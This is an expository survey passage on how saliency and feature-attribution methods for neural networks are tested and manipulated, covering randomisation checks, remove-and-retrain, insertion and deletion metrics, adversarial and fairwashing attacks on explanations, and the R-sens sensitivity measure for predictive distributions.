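A map that explains a network should change when the network changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this idea into two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared each new map with the original. In the second, they trained a network on shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

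The plain gradient passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which uses gradients with respect to the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. Guided backpropagation, which computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU on the way back, failed. Its maps stayed almost the same however many layers were random. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies GradCAM maps by guided backpropagation maps, failed too.

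The failed maps looked plausible because they resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. Adebayo and colleagues show how this can happen in a network with one convolutional layer, which applies the same small filter across the image. The gradient at a pixel depends only on the filter and on which nearby ReLUs are active. In a uniform area such as sky, the same ReLUs are active throughout and the gradient is constant, so outlines stand out even if the filter is random.

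For integrated gradients, the result depends on whether the analyst keeps the signs of the scores. An earlier workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo et al., 2018), had reported that random and trained networks produce similar explanations. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied in *A Note about* that this similarity came from using a black baseline and ignoring the signs. Nearly 80% of a typical image of a handwritten digit is black, and with a black baseline, integrated gradients give those pixels a score of zero in any network. Once the analyst drops the signs of the other scores, the shared zeros push the rank correlation between two maps close to 1.

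Among the non-black pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4 when Sundararajan and Taly randomised the output layer. This correlation remained because the scores are multiplied by pixel values; random numbers multiplied by the same values also had a correlation of 0.42. The correlation between signed scores fell to zero. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* reports the same drop for a large photograph classifier, although a person could still make out the bird in the map. The signed scores of integrated gradients thus depend on the trained weights, but a viewer who sees only their brightness could miss the change.

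### Objections to the randomisation test

A map can also stay the same because the task is too easy. If an image contains only a digit, both a trained and an untrained network may respond mainly to the digit, so similar maps would be correct. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, designed tasks without this problem. In one, they paired a photograph from one group of classes, such as espresso, with a photograph from another, such as a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from the first group. With both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation, maps for the untrained network highlighted both photographs, while maps for the trained network highlighted only the espresso. The evidence is mainly example maps, but it does show that guided backpropagation can respond to training.

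Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raise two further objections. The first is that the test favors noisy maps. A common measure of similarity between two maps depends on their covariance, which is about zero if the maps are independent noise. A method that drew a fresh random map each time would therefore get an excellent score. Gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which may explain part of their success in the test.

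The second objection is that randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, nothing above them can respond to it either, so a faithful map should leave the grass dark both before and after randomisation. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer in networks with skip connections, which carry values past a layer unchanged, even the logits stayed correlated with their original values.

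They also replaced highlighted regions with blurred copies and recorded how the prediction changed. On this test, guided backpropagation clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. So did several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the output among the units of each layer in proportion to their contributions. The two tests thus rank guided backpropagation in opposite ways.

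*Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes the randomisation test as necessary but not sufficient, and *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses it only as a complement to other tests. *Playing the Network Backward* compares the backward computations instead of the finished maps. This comparison separates trained from randomised networks even when their maps look alike, so reducing the computation to one score per pixel loses some information about the weights. The comparison may help researchers who study the method, but a user who sees only the map still can't tell the networks apart.

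### Removing the highlighted pixels

If a network relies on certain pixels, removing them should make its predictions worse. A deletion test removes pixels in order of their scores, highest first, and measures how much the output falls. But an image with many greyed-out pixels is unlike anything in the training data, so the output may fall because the image is unfamiliar rather than because information was lost.

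Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much this matters. Their network classified 76.68% of ordinary photographs correctly, but its accuracy fell to 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour. A new network trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information was still there, but the original network couldn't use it.

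Hooker and colleagues therefore proposed remove and retrain (ROAR). The analyst removes the top-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trains a new network from scratch and measures its accuracy. If the ranking is good, accuracy should fall quickly. They checked the method on artificial data with 16 predictors, only four of them informative, by ranking the 12 uninformative predictors first. Without retraining, accuracy fell early, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it stayed level until all 12 had been removed.

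On three collections of photographs, the gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than a random ranking, whether 10% or 90% of the pixels were removed. SmoothGrad with 15 noisy copies was no better than random. Its variants SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, did far better than random.

Signs seem to explain part of the difference. Squaring a single map can change how it ranks the inputs only by removing the signs, and this alone lifted the three basic methods slightly above random. Averaging adds a second effect because slopes of opposite sign cancel in SmoothGrad but not in SmoothGrad-Squared, which is a local version of the mean squared derivative $\nu_d$.

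Retraining also creates problems. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that the new network can use the positions of the missing pixels as a clue. If a map marked a bird perfectly, removing the marked pixels would leave a bird-shaped hole, from which the new network might still recognise the bird. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) finds that the test is biased towards blurry maps. Blurring a map adds no information about the network, so a better score after blurring isn't evidence of a better explanation. This bias may have helped the two winning variants, which tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed scattered pixels.

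ROAR also evaluates a different model from the one the map explains. In the tape-measure example, a ranking that puts $x_1$ first is right for the model $3x_1$, which never uses $x_2$. But after the analyst removes $x_1$ and retrains, the new model uses $x_2$ and predicts just as well. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until all redundant inputs are gone. Their results are good evidence about where the images contain information a network can learn from, but weaker evidence about what the original network used.

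### Why rankings of methods change with the metric

Most evaluations still avoid retraining because it takes so much computation. They often combine deletion with an insertion test, which starts from an empty image and adds the highest-ranked pixels first. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) follows the usual convention of replacing missing pixels with zero for deletion and with a blurred copy of the image for insertion. The two tests therefore show the network different kinds of unfamiliar image.

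The table shows results by Myana and colleagues for MobileNetV4, a small image classifier. The accuracy score measures how often the network is right as pixels are restored to a blurred image. IDGI is a variant of integrated gradients that divides each step's increase in output among the pixels in proportion to their squared gradients.

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Accuracy (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
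|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.169 | 0.602 | 0.467 |
| Blur integrated gradients | 0.179 | 0.667 | 0.457 |
| Guided integrated gradients | 0.356 | 0.584 | 0.563 |
| IDGI | 0.283 | 0.722 | 0.364 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.077 | 0.409 | 0.560 |
| Entropy-regularised integrated gradients | 0.412 | 0.723 | 0.363 |

Guided integrated gradients came second on insertion and last on deletion. On another network, ResNet101, ordinary integrated gradients had the best accuracy score but came third on insertion and deletion. The method that looks best can therefore depend on which score an analyst reports.

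Such disagreements would remain even if removal caused no artefacts. One example is $f = \max(0.6x_1,\, x_2x_3)$, where all three inputs equal 1 and removing an input sets it to 0. The best single input to keep is $x_1$, which gives 0.6, but the best pair is $x_2$ and $x_3$, which gives 1. Insertion favours the order $x_1, x_2, x_3$, with outputs of 0.6, 0.6 and 1 as the inputs return. Deletion favours $x_2, x_1, x_3$, because removing $x_2$ first lowers the output to 0.6, whereas removing $x_1$ first leaves it at 1. Møller and colleagues show that one ranking can be best for every number of inputs if each best set contains the smaller best sets, but here the best pair does not contain $x_1$.

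They also trained a second network to produce maps with high insertion scores. It did well on other scores too and passed the randomisation test. Calling its maps better explanations requires accepting the insertion score as the goal, which they state as an assumption. They still describe how to verify attribution maps as an open research question.

### Small changes to the image

For $f = \max(x_1, x_2)$, the output at (1, 0.99) is 1 and the gradient is (1, 0), so the explanation attributes the output entirely to $x_1$. At (0.99, 1), the output is still 1 but the gradient is (0, 1). Changing each input by 0.01 has reversed the explanation without affecting the prediction. Integrated gradients from a baseline of zero also reverse, because the input that is larger at the end of the path is larger all along it.

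Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, used 512 photographs to test whether small changes to an image could alter its saliency map without altering the predicted class. Each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, could change by at most 8. Even random changes of this size replaced, on average, more than 70% of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels for the gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. Changes designed to disrupt the map were far more effective, and in one case they moved its focus from a lorry to a cloud. Integrated gradients were the hardest of the three to manipulate.

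Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and chose what the new map should show. If $h(\mathbf{x})$ is the map for image $\mathbf{x}$, they searched for a nearby image $\mathbf{x}'$ that minimises

$$\left\|h(\mathbf{x}') - h^{\text{target}}\right\|^2 + \gamma\left\|f(\mathbf{x}') - f(\mathbf{x})\right\|^2.$$

The first term moves the map towards the target, and the second keeps the network's outputs nearly the same. They used this to give a photograph of a dog the map of a cat. They tested 100 images for each of six methods: the gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, LRP and pattern attribution, which multiplies the weights by learned patterns during the backward pass. No classification changed, and the median change in the outputs was about 0.001.

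Both groups attribute the effect to curvature. For a small change $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ in the input, the gradient changes by approximately $H\boldsymbol{\delta}$, where $H$ is the Hessian. In a ReLU network, the gradient instead changes abruptly where the input crosses from one linear region to another. The gradient is perpendicular to the contour of equal output. In the example, that contour has a right-angled corner at (1, 1), so a short step around the corner turns the gradient by 90 degrees.

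Ghorbani and colleagues add that high dimension makes the effect larger. For a single unit $g(\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{x})$, a small change $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ alters every derivative by the same proportion, $\mathbf{w}^\top\boldsymbol{\delta}\, g''/g'$. If all $D$ weights are equal and $\mathbf{w}$ has length 1, changing every input by $\epsilon$ makes $\mathbf{w}^\top\boldsymbol{\delta}$ equal to $\epsilon\sqrt{D}$, which is $388\epsilon$ for a colour photograph with 150,528 inputs. Changing every derivative by the same proportion preserves the ranking of the inputs, which can change only if the network combines several units with different weights, as large networks do.

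Dombrowski and colleagues reduce the curvature by replacing each ReLU with SoftPlus when they compute the map. They prove that the gradient's direction can then change by at most $\beta C$ times the distance moved along the contour, where $\beta$ is the sharpness of the SoftPlus and $C$ depends on the weights. For example, if a network computes the maximum as $x_2 + \max(0, x_1 - x_2)$, SoftPlus with $\beta = 10$ gives slopes of 0.52 and 0.48 at the first point and 0.48 and 0.52 at the second. The proof covers only the gradient, but in their experiments smoothing also made the other methods more robust. SmoothGrad had a similar effect but required 10 to 50 times as many passes.

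Ghorbani and colleagues emphasise that the gradient is correct at both points. The network's local slopes differ between two images that look the same to a person, so it is a mistake to assume that a map for one image also holds for its neighbours.

### Correlated predictors

A partial derivative describes a change in one predictor while the others stay fixed, which rarely happens when predictors are correlated. If the two tape measures' standardised readings again have a correlation of 0.999, the first reading has a standard deviation of only about 0.045 among people with the same second reading. Raising the first reading by one overall standard deviation while fixing the second therefore moves it by about 22 of these smaller standard deviations, giving a pair of readings unlike anyone's in the data.

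Training determines how the predictions change when both readings rise together, but it barely constrains the slope for either reading alone, as the formulas $3x_1$ and $10x_1 - 7x_2$ showed.

Someone could exploit this freedom on purpose. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, give the example of a bank that scores loan applicants with weights of 0.9 for gender and 0.1 for income. An auditor who looked at the gradient would notice the discrimination. The bank then adds taxes paid, which are always 0.4 times income, and changes the score to

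$$0.9\,x_{\text{gender}} + 0.1\,x_{\text{income}} + 1000\,(0.4\,x_{\text{income}} - x_{\text{taxes}}).$$

The term in brackets is zero for every applicant, so every decision stays the same. But the gradient is now 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1000 for taxes, which makes gender look negligible.

Anders and colleagues prove a general version. If the data vary in only $d$ of $D$ possible directions, then for any classifier and any chosen target, there is another classifier that has the same outputs on all the data and a gradient close to the target. After suitable rescaling, the mean squared difference between the gradient and the target is at most $d/D$. If photographs varied in 1,000 of 150,528 directions, this bound would be less than 0.01. The theorem covers the gradient, gradient times input and one version of LRP.

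Their remedy is to keep only the part of the gradient that lies along the directions in which the data vary. In the loan example, this gives about 0.90 for gender, 0.09 for income and 0.03 for taxes under both the original and the manipulated formula. In the tape-measure example, it gives 1.5 for each reading under both formulas. With images, an analyst first has to estimate these directions, which is much harder.

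The projected gradient also measures something different from the ordinary derivative. The formula $3x_1$ doesn't use the second tape measure, but its projected gradient gives that tape measure half the credit. The ordinary derivative for the second tape measure is zero, which is the right value for predicting what would happen if it broke. The projection is more useful for explaining why predictions differ between real people.

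### What complete attributions cannot show

Completeness does not solve these problems. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim, 2024) examines methods that are complete and linear. A method is linear if its attributions for the sum of two models are the sums of its attributions for each model. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on game theory, have both properties. The paper proves that, for reasonably flexible classes of models, such attributions can be no better than random guessing for inferring how a model behaves near an input, for example whether raising a predictor slightly would raise the output.

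Two models flexible enough to curve between the baseline and the input can have the same attributions but respond in opposite directions to a small change in the input. For example, let $f(x) = x + \sin(2\pi x)$ and $g(x) = x - \sin(2\pi x)$, with a baseline of 0. Both functions equal 0 at $x = 0$ and 1 at $x = 1$, so any complete method gives $x = 1$ an attribution of 1 in both. But the slope at $x = 1$ is about 7.3 for $f$ and −5.3 for $g$, so a small increase in $x$ would raise $f$ and lower $g$.

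The theorem does not cover the plain gradient or SmoothGrad, because they are not complete. It also does not cover entropy-regularised integrated gradients, which are complete but not linear, although the example with one input does apply to them.

In that example, the plain gradient correctly shows which way each output would move. It is guaranteed to do so only for small changes at the given input, with all other predictors fixed. Most of the failures in these tests arise when people use the gradient to judge what happens if a whole object disappears, if the image changes slightly, or if income and taxes rise together. Guided backpropagation lacks even this guarantee because it doesn't compute the derivative of the model's output. For a larger change that an analyst can specify, such as a rise in income with the matching rise in taxes, it is safer to make the change and rerun the model.

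## How can a predictive distribution be differentiated?

The measures described so far differentiate a single number, such as a predicted rent or a logit. A probabilistic model returns a distribution for each case, and differentiating only its mean ignores its spread. Paananen and colleagues propose R-sens, which expresses the difference between the distributions for a case and a slightly altered case as one number, then differentiates that number.

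### The gap between two distributions

The most common choice is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions with densities $p$ and $q$, it is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \int p(y)\,\ln\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\,dy.$$

The logarithm measures how much more probable an outcome is under $p$ than under $q$, and the integral averages this over outcomes drawn from $p$. The divergence is zero if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. For two Gaussians with the same standard deviation $s$ and means a distance $\delta$ apart, it equals $\delta^2/2s^2$. If the means are 2 apart, the divergence is 2 when $s = 1$ but only 0.125 when $s = 4$, because the two wide distributions largely overlap.

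The KL divergence belongs to a family named after the mathematician Alfréd Rényi. The Rényi divergence of order $\alpha$ is

$$D_\alpha(p\,\|\,q) = \frac{1}{\alpha - 1}\,\ln\int p(y)^{\alpha}\,q(y)^{1-\alpha}\,dy.$$

This formula holds for any positive $\alpha$ other than 1, and the KL divergence is its limit as $\alpha$ approaches 1. Van Erven and Harremoës (2012) show in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* that the divergence never decreases as $\alpha$ grows. For the two Gaussians with equal spread, the divergence is $\alpha\delta^2/2s^2$, which is proportional to $\alpha$. The order can matter much more when the spreads are unequal. If $p$ has a variance of 4 and $q$ a variance of 1, with equal means, the KL divergence is 0.81, but the divergence of order 2 is infinite because $p$ gives far more probability to extreme outcomes.

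### Why the first derivative does not work

Let $\tilde{\mathbf{x}}$ be a copy of a case $\mathbf{x}$ with its $d$-th predictor changed by an amount $h$. The divergence from $p(y|\mathbf{x})$ to $p(y|\tilde{\mathbf{x}})$ is a function of $h$ that is zero at $h = 0$ and never negative, so it has a minimum there. A smooth function has zero slope at a minimum, so the first derivative at $h = 0$ is zero for every predictor in every case, whether or not the predictor affects the prediction.

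The second derivative differs between predictors. If the mean is $bx$ and the standard deviation is a constant $s$, the divergence after a step $h$ is $\alpha b^2h^2/2s^2$, and its second derivative is $\alpha b^2/s^2$. Taking the square root turns this back into a rate per unit of the predictor, $\sqrt{\alpha}\,|b|/s$. For $\alpha = 1$, this rate is the absolute slope divided by the standard deviation.

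This argument works only if the divergence is smooth at $h = 0$. Suppose a model predicts that the outcome is spread evenly between $x$ and $x + 1$. After even a tiny step, some outcomes that were possible become impossible, so the KL divergence is infinite. The divergence of order 1/2 stays finite but equals $-2\ln(1 - |h|)$, which has a corner at zero and no derivative there. Van Erven and Harremoës state the general result only for "sufficiently regular" models. *Privacy Amplification Persists under Unlimited Synthetic Data Release* (2026) lists sufficient conditions. One is that all the distributions have the same possible outcomes, which holds for Gaussians but not for the example above.

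### From the parameters to the predictors

A predictive distribution usually has a few parameters $\boldsymbol{\lambda} = (\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_M)$, such as a mean and a standard deviation, that depend on $\mathbf{x}$. The second derivative then combines two rates, how fast the divergence grows as the parameters change and how fast the parameters change with $x_d$.

The first of these is given by the Fisher information, a matrix with the entries

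$$\mathcal{I}_{kl}(\boldsymbol{\lambda}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(y|\boldsymbol{\lambda})}\left[\frac{\partial \ln p(y|\boldsymbol{\lambda})}{\partial \lambda_k}\,\frac{\partial \ln p(y|\boldsymbol{\lambda})}{\partial \lambda_l}\right].$$

A diagonal entry is large if a small change in that parameter noticeably changes the probabilities of typical outcomes.

The link to the Rényi divergence takes only a few steps for a single parameter $\theta$. Let $G(\tilde\theta)$ be the integral inside the logarithm, with one density at $\theta$ and the other at a nearby value $\tilde\theta$:

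1. At $\tilde\theta = \theta$, the two powers combine into one density, so $G = 1$.
2. The first derivative of $G$ there is proportional to the average of $\partial \ln p/\partial\theta$. That average is zero because a density integrates to 1 for every $\theta$.
3. The second derivative of $G$ there is $\alpha(\alpha - 1)\,\mathcal{I}(\theta)$.
4. The divergence is $\ln G/(\alpha - 1)$, so its second derivative is $\alpha\,\mathcal{I}(\theta)$.

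For small steps, it makes no difference which of the two densities is perturbed. *An information upper bound for probability sensitivity* (2022), which uses the same approximation for engineering models, confirms this for the KL divergence. The result can depend on which density is perturbed when the steps are larger.

With several parameters, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial^2 D_\alpha}{\partial \tilde{x}_d^2} = \left(\frac{\partial\boldsymbol{\lambda}}{\partial x_d}\right)^{\!\top} H_{\boldsymbol{\lambda}}\left(\frac{\partial\boldsymbol{\lambda}}{\partial x_d}\right) + \left(\nabla_{\boldsymbol{\lambda}} D_\alpha\right)^{\top}\frac{\partial^2\boldsymbol{\lambda}}{\partial x_d^2},$$

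where $H_{\boldsymbol{\lambda}}$ contains the second derivatives of the divergence with respect to the parameters. The last term vanishes because the gradient $\nabla_{\boldsymbol{\lambda}} D_\alpha$ is zero where the distributions coincide. Replacing $H_{\boldsymbol{\lambda}}$ by $\alpha\,\mathcal{I}(\boldsymbol{\lambda})$ and taking the square root gives the definition by Paananen and colleagues:

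$$\text{R-sens}(\mathbf{x}, x_d, \alpha) = \sqrt{\alpha\left(\frac{\partial\boldsymbol{\lambda}}{\partial x_d}\right)^{\!\top}\mathcal{I}(\boldsymbol{\lambda})\left(\frac{\partial\boldsymbol{\lambda}}{\partial x_d}\right)}.$$

The order $\alpha$ appears only as a factor $\sqrt{\alpha}$, which is the same for every predictor and case. Changing $\alpha$ from 1 to 2 multiplies all scores by 1.41 without changing their ranking. Paananen and colleagues use $\alpha = 1$ throughout, and the rest of this section does too. To score a predictor for a whole dataset, they average its R-sens over the cases, just as the EAD averages absolute slopes.

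They suggest that other families of divergences might give different results. However, *Privacy Amplification Persists under Unlimited Synthetic Data Release* points out that the Fisher information is also the second derivative of most $f$-divergences, a broad class of measures based on the ratio of two densities. The ranking would mostly stay the same within that class.

### Gaussian predictions

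For a Gaussian with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the log density is $-\ln s - (y-m)^2/2s^2$ plus a constant. With $z = (y - m)/s$, its derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial \ln p}{\partial m} = \frac{z}{s}, \qquad \frac{\partial \ln p}{\partial s} = \frac{z^2 - 1}{s}.$$

Since $z$ is a standard normal variable, $z^2$ has an average of 1 and $z^2 - 1$ has an average square of 2. The Fisher information is therefore $1/s^2$ for the mean and $2/s^2$ for the standard deviation. The off-diagonal entry is zero by symmetry. R-sens becomes

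$$\text{R-sens}^2 = \frac{\left(\dfrac{\partial m}{\partial x_d}\right)^2 + 2\left(\dfrac{\partial s}{\partial x_d}\right)^2}{s^2}.$$

If the mean has a slope of 2 and the standard deviation is constant at $s = 1$, R-sens is 2, the same as the absolute slope. With the same slope and $s = 4$, it is 0.5. If the mean doesn't change with $x_d$, but the standard deviation is 1 and rises by 0.5 per unit of $x_d$, the derivative of the mean is 0, while R-sens is $\sqrt{2 \times 0.25} \approx 0.71$.

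Dividing by the spread is optional, and an older measure just adds the squared slopes of the mean and the standard deviation. Arvanitidis, González-Duque and colleagues (2021) describe it in *Pulling back information geometry*, a paper about models that generate data. The measure would give 2 in each of the first two cases and 0.5 in the third. It responds to changes in the spread, but doesn't give less weight to a slope where the prediction is uncertain.

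Dividing by the standard deviation also means that R-sens can be high when the effect is small. A slope of 0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.001 gives a score of 10, five times that of the first example. As the standard deviation shrinks towards zero, the score grows without limit, so R-sens has no finite value for a model that returns exact predictions. An analyst who needs to know how many euros a prediction would change by still needs the slope.

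### A predictor with a coefficient of zero

Paananen and colleagues illustrate the two terms with Bayesian linear regression. The noise is Gaussian, but its variance is unknown, so the predictive distribution is a Student-t, a bell curve with heavier tails. It has $\nu = N - D$ degrees of freedom, for $N$ observations and $D$ coefficients. Its centre is $\mathbf{x}^\top\hat{\boldsymbol\beta}$, with $\hat{\boldsymbol\beta}$ the estimated coefficients, and its squared scale is

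$$\tau^2 = s^2\left(1 + \mathbf{x}^\top(X^\top X)^{-1}\mathbf{x}\right),$$

where $X$ contains the observed predictors and $s^2$ is now the estimated noise variance. Write $V_d$ for the $d$-th entry of $(X^\top X)^{-1}\mathbf{x}$. The centre has the slope $\hat\beta_d$ and the squared scale has the slope $2s^2V_d$. With the Fisher information of the Student-t distribution, this gives

$$\text{R-sens}^2 = \frac{(\nu + 1)\,\hat\beta_d^2 + 2\nu s^4V_d^2/\tau^2}{(\nu + 3)\,\tau^2}.$$

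In the earlier example of a line of slope 1 fitted to ten observations, with $s = 0.5$ and a sum of squared predictor values of 10, R-sens is 1.80 at $x = 0.5$, among the observations, and 0.56 at $x = 10$, far outside them. The score is lower at $x = 10$ because $\tau^2$, which is in the denominator, rises from 0.26 to 2.75.

Now add a second predictor with an estimated coefficient of exactly zero. Assume that it is uncorrelated with the first and has the same sum of squares, and keep the first predictor at 0. The first term in the formula vanishes, and with $\nu = 8$ the rest simplifies to

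$$\text{R-sens} = \sqrt{\frac{16}{11}}\;\frac{|x_2|}{10 + x_2^2}.$$

This is 0 at $x_2 = 0$, 0.17 at $x_2 = 2$ and 0.11 at $x_2 = 10$, with a peak of 0.19 near $x_2 = 3.2$. The predictor scores above zero because the data include few cases with extreme values of $x_2$, so uncertainty about the coefficient matters more there and widens the predictive distribution. Paananen and colleagues found the same pattern in their own simulation, which had ten observations and true coefficients of 1 and 0. The slope of the mean accounted for most of the first predictor's score, and the change in spread accounted for most of the second's.

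Uncertainty about the model therefore lowers R-sens by widening the prediction and raises it by making the prediction's width change with the predictor. When the coefficient is zero, the score correctly shows that the predictive distribution depends on $x_2$, but it is not evidence that $x_2$ affects the outcome. The score shrinks with more data. If the sum of squares were 1,000 instead of 10, with correspondingly more observations, the score at $x_2 = 2$ would be about 0.003.

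### What the outcome reveals about the predictor

For $\alpha = 1$, R-sens can also be written without any reference to the parameters:

$$\text{R-sens}^2 = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(y|\mathbf{x})}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \ln p(y|\mathbf{x})}{\partial x_d}\right)^2\right].$$

This is the Fisher information that the outcome carries about $x_d$ when $x_d$ is treated as an unknown parameter. Arvanitidis and colleagues prove the equality for the latent variables of generative models, and the same chain-rule argument applies to predictors.

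Suppose someone estimates $x_d$ from one outcome, knowing the model and every other predictor. By the Cramér–Rao bound, an unbiased estimate has a standard error of at least 1/R-sens. In the Gaussian example with a slope of 2, the natural estimate of $x_d$ has a standard error of $s/2$, which equals 1/R-sens. This is 0.5 when $s = 1$ and 2 when $s = 4$. In the third example, the outcome is still informative about $x_d$ because a large deviation from the mean suggests a high value.

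This interpretation explains why the outcome's units do not affect the score. If a predicted rent rises by 12 euros per square metre and has a standard deviation of 100 euros, R-sens is 0.12 per square metre. In cents, the slope and the standard deviation are both 100 times as large, so R-sens is the same. Taking the logarithm of a positive outcome also leaves the score unchanged if the predictive distribution is converted exactly, because the logarithm is reversible. Recording the outcome more coarsely can lower the score but cannot raise it. If an analyst records only whether a Gaussian outcome falls above or below its predicted mean, a score of 2 drops to 1.6.

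The predictor's units still matter, as they do for the slope, and the same standardisation makes scores comparable.

Like the EAD, R-sens has no sign, so the analyst must report the slope as well to show the direction of an effect. For a Gaussian, the analyst can also report the two terms separately, because their total doesn't show whether the mean or the spread changes.

### Moving several predictors together

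R-sens changes one predictor at a time. To describe joint changes, one can put the derivatives of the parameters with respect to all predictors in a matrix $J$ and compute

$$G(\mathbf{x}) = J^\top\,\mathcal{I}(\boldsymbol{\lambda})\,J.$$

The diagonal entries of $G$ are the squared R-sens values. The sensitivity to a change in the direction $\mathbf{v}$ is $\sqrt{\mathbf{v}^\top G\,\mathbf{v}}$. *FRInGe* applies this matrix to image classifiers without storing it, by computing its product with one direction at a time.

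Kiroriwal, Pfrommer and Beyerer (2026) note in *Bayesian Optimization with Fisher Information Geometry* that for a single Gaussian outcome the matrix has rank at most 2, since only the mean and the spread can change. A model with 20 predictors therefore has at least 18 independent directions in which a tiny move does not change the prediction, even if all 20 predictors have a high R-sens. For $m = x_1 + x_2$ with constant spread, one such direction is to raise $x_1$ and lower $x_2$ by the same amount.

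The matrix helps with correlated predictors. In the tape-measure example with a constant spread of 1, R-sens equals the absolute slope, so the two readings score 3 and 0 under $3x_1$ but 10 and 7 under $10x_1 - 7x_2$. The matrix also gives the sensitivity when both readings rise by the same amount, which is 3 under both formulas.

Changing only one of two highly correlated readings leads away from the data, where predictions are more uncertain. R-sens mostly misses this increase in uncertainty because it appears only after a larger step. Suppose a Bayesian regression uses two standardised readings from each of 100 people, and the readings have a correlation of 0.999. For someone with readings of (1, 1), the predictive variance is about $1.01s^2$, and it rises to about $6s^2$ at (0, 1). But at (1, 1) the variance has a slope of only about $0.01s^2$ per unit of either reading, so it adds almost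 nothing to R-sens.

### Noise and ignorance in one score

Paananen and colleagues present R-sens as a way of including epistemic uncertainty, but its formula uses the spread of the whole predictive distribution, which also contains aleatoric uncertainty. In the first section's example with an aleatoric variance of 9 and an epistemic variance of 4, a slope of 2 and a constant spread give an R-sens score of $2/\sqrt{13} \approx 0.55$. Swapping the two variances leaves the score unchanged. If more data removed all the epistemic variance and left the slope at 2, the score would rise to 0.67 with the original variances and to 1 with the swapped ones. An analyst cannot tell from R-sens alone which of the two cases applies.

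Paananen and colleagues also state that, for a sufficiently regular model, R-sens tends to the absolute slope of the mean as the data grow. That holds, up to a constant factor, if the remaining noise has the same spread everywhere. Otherwise it can fail even with unlimited data. Suppose households spend half their income on average, with a standard deviation of one tenth of their income. The slope is 0.5 at every income $x$, but

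$$\text{R-sens} = \frac{\sqrt{0.5^2 + 2 \times 0.1^2}}{0.1x} \approx \frac{5.2}{x}.$$

With amounts in thousands of euros, the score is 5.2 at an income of 1 and 0.52 at an income of 10. The model has no uncertainty about the mean or the spread, so the score is lower only because spending varies more among richer households. An analyst may want this score to judge how visible the effect of income is in individual outcomes. The plain slope is the right quantity for estimating how average spending responds to income.

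A low score can also mean that the model has no information. In the earlier Gaussian process fitted to a single observation at $x = 0$, with outcome noise included, R-sens is 0.88 at $x = 1$ and 0.03 at $x = 3$. By $x = 3$, the mean and variance have nearly returned to their prior values, so they barely change with $x$. R-sens is therefore misleadingly small there, as the plain slope was.

Kiroriwal and colleagues study this effect in Bayesian optimisation, where a model such as a Gaussian process is used to choose the next setting to try in an expensive experiment. An acquisition function rates each candidate setting. They prove that the squared gradient of this function is at most the sum of the squared R-sens values, multiplied by a factor that depends on the acquisition function and the prediction. Far from the observations, that sum falls close to zero, so a gradient-based search has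 almost no indication of which way to move. An unexplored region can therefore look insensitive in every direction, although nothing is known about the true function there.

### The earlier finite-difference method

R-sens grew out of a method that uses a small but finite step. Paananen, Piironen and colleagues (2017), in *Variable selection for Gaussian processes via sensitivity analysis*, wanted to rank the predictors of a Gaussian process. The usual way was to compare the length-scales of the kernel, which tends to favour predictors with nonlinear effects. Their KL method instead moves one predictor by $\Delta$ and computes

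$$r_d(\mathbf{x}, \Delta) = \frac{\sqrt{2\,D_{\text{KL}}\left[p(y|\mathbf{x})\,\|\,p(y|\mathbf{x} + \Delta\mathbf{e}_d)\right]}}{\Delta},$$

where $\mathbf{e}_d$ is 1 for the $d$-th predictor and 0 for the others. Averaging over the training cases gives the predictor's score.

For a small step $\Delta$, the KL divergence is approximately $\tfrac12\Delta^2$ times its second derivative. The KL method doubles the divergence, takes the square root and divides by $\Delta$, so its result is close to R-sens with $\alpha = 1$. In the example with a constant mean and $s = 1 + 0.5x$, R-sens at $x = 0$ is 0.707, and the KL method gives 0.51 for $\Delta = 1$, 0.68 for $\Delta = 0.1$ and 0.704 for $\Delta = 0.01$.

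As with other finite differences, rounding error dominates the result if the step is too small. At $\Delta = 10^{-8}$, the divergence in this example is only about $2.5 \times 10^{-17}$. In a test with eight predictors, the results were the same for steps between $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-2}$. Paananen, Piironen and colleagues recommend $10^{-4}$ for standardised predictors.

The KL method needs a formula for the divergence, which many software libraries provide, but no derivatives of the parameters. R-sens avoids both the choice of a step and the rounding error. The two methods give practically identical scores when the step is appropriate.

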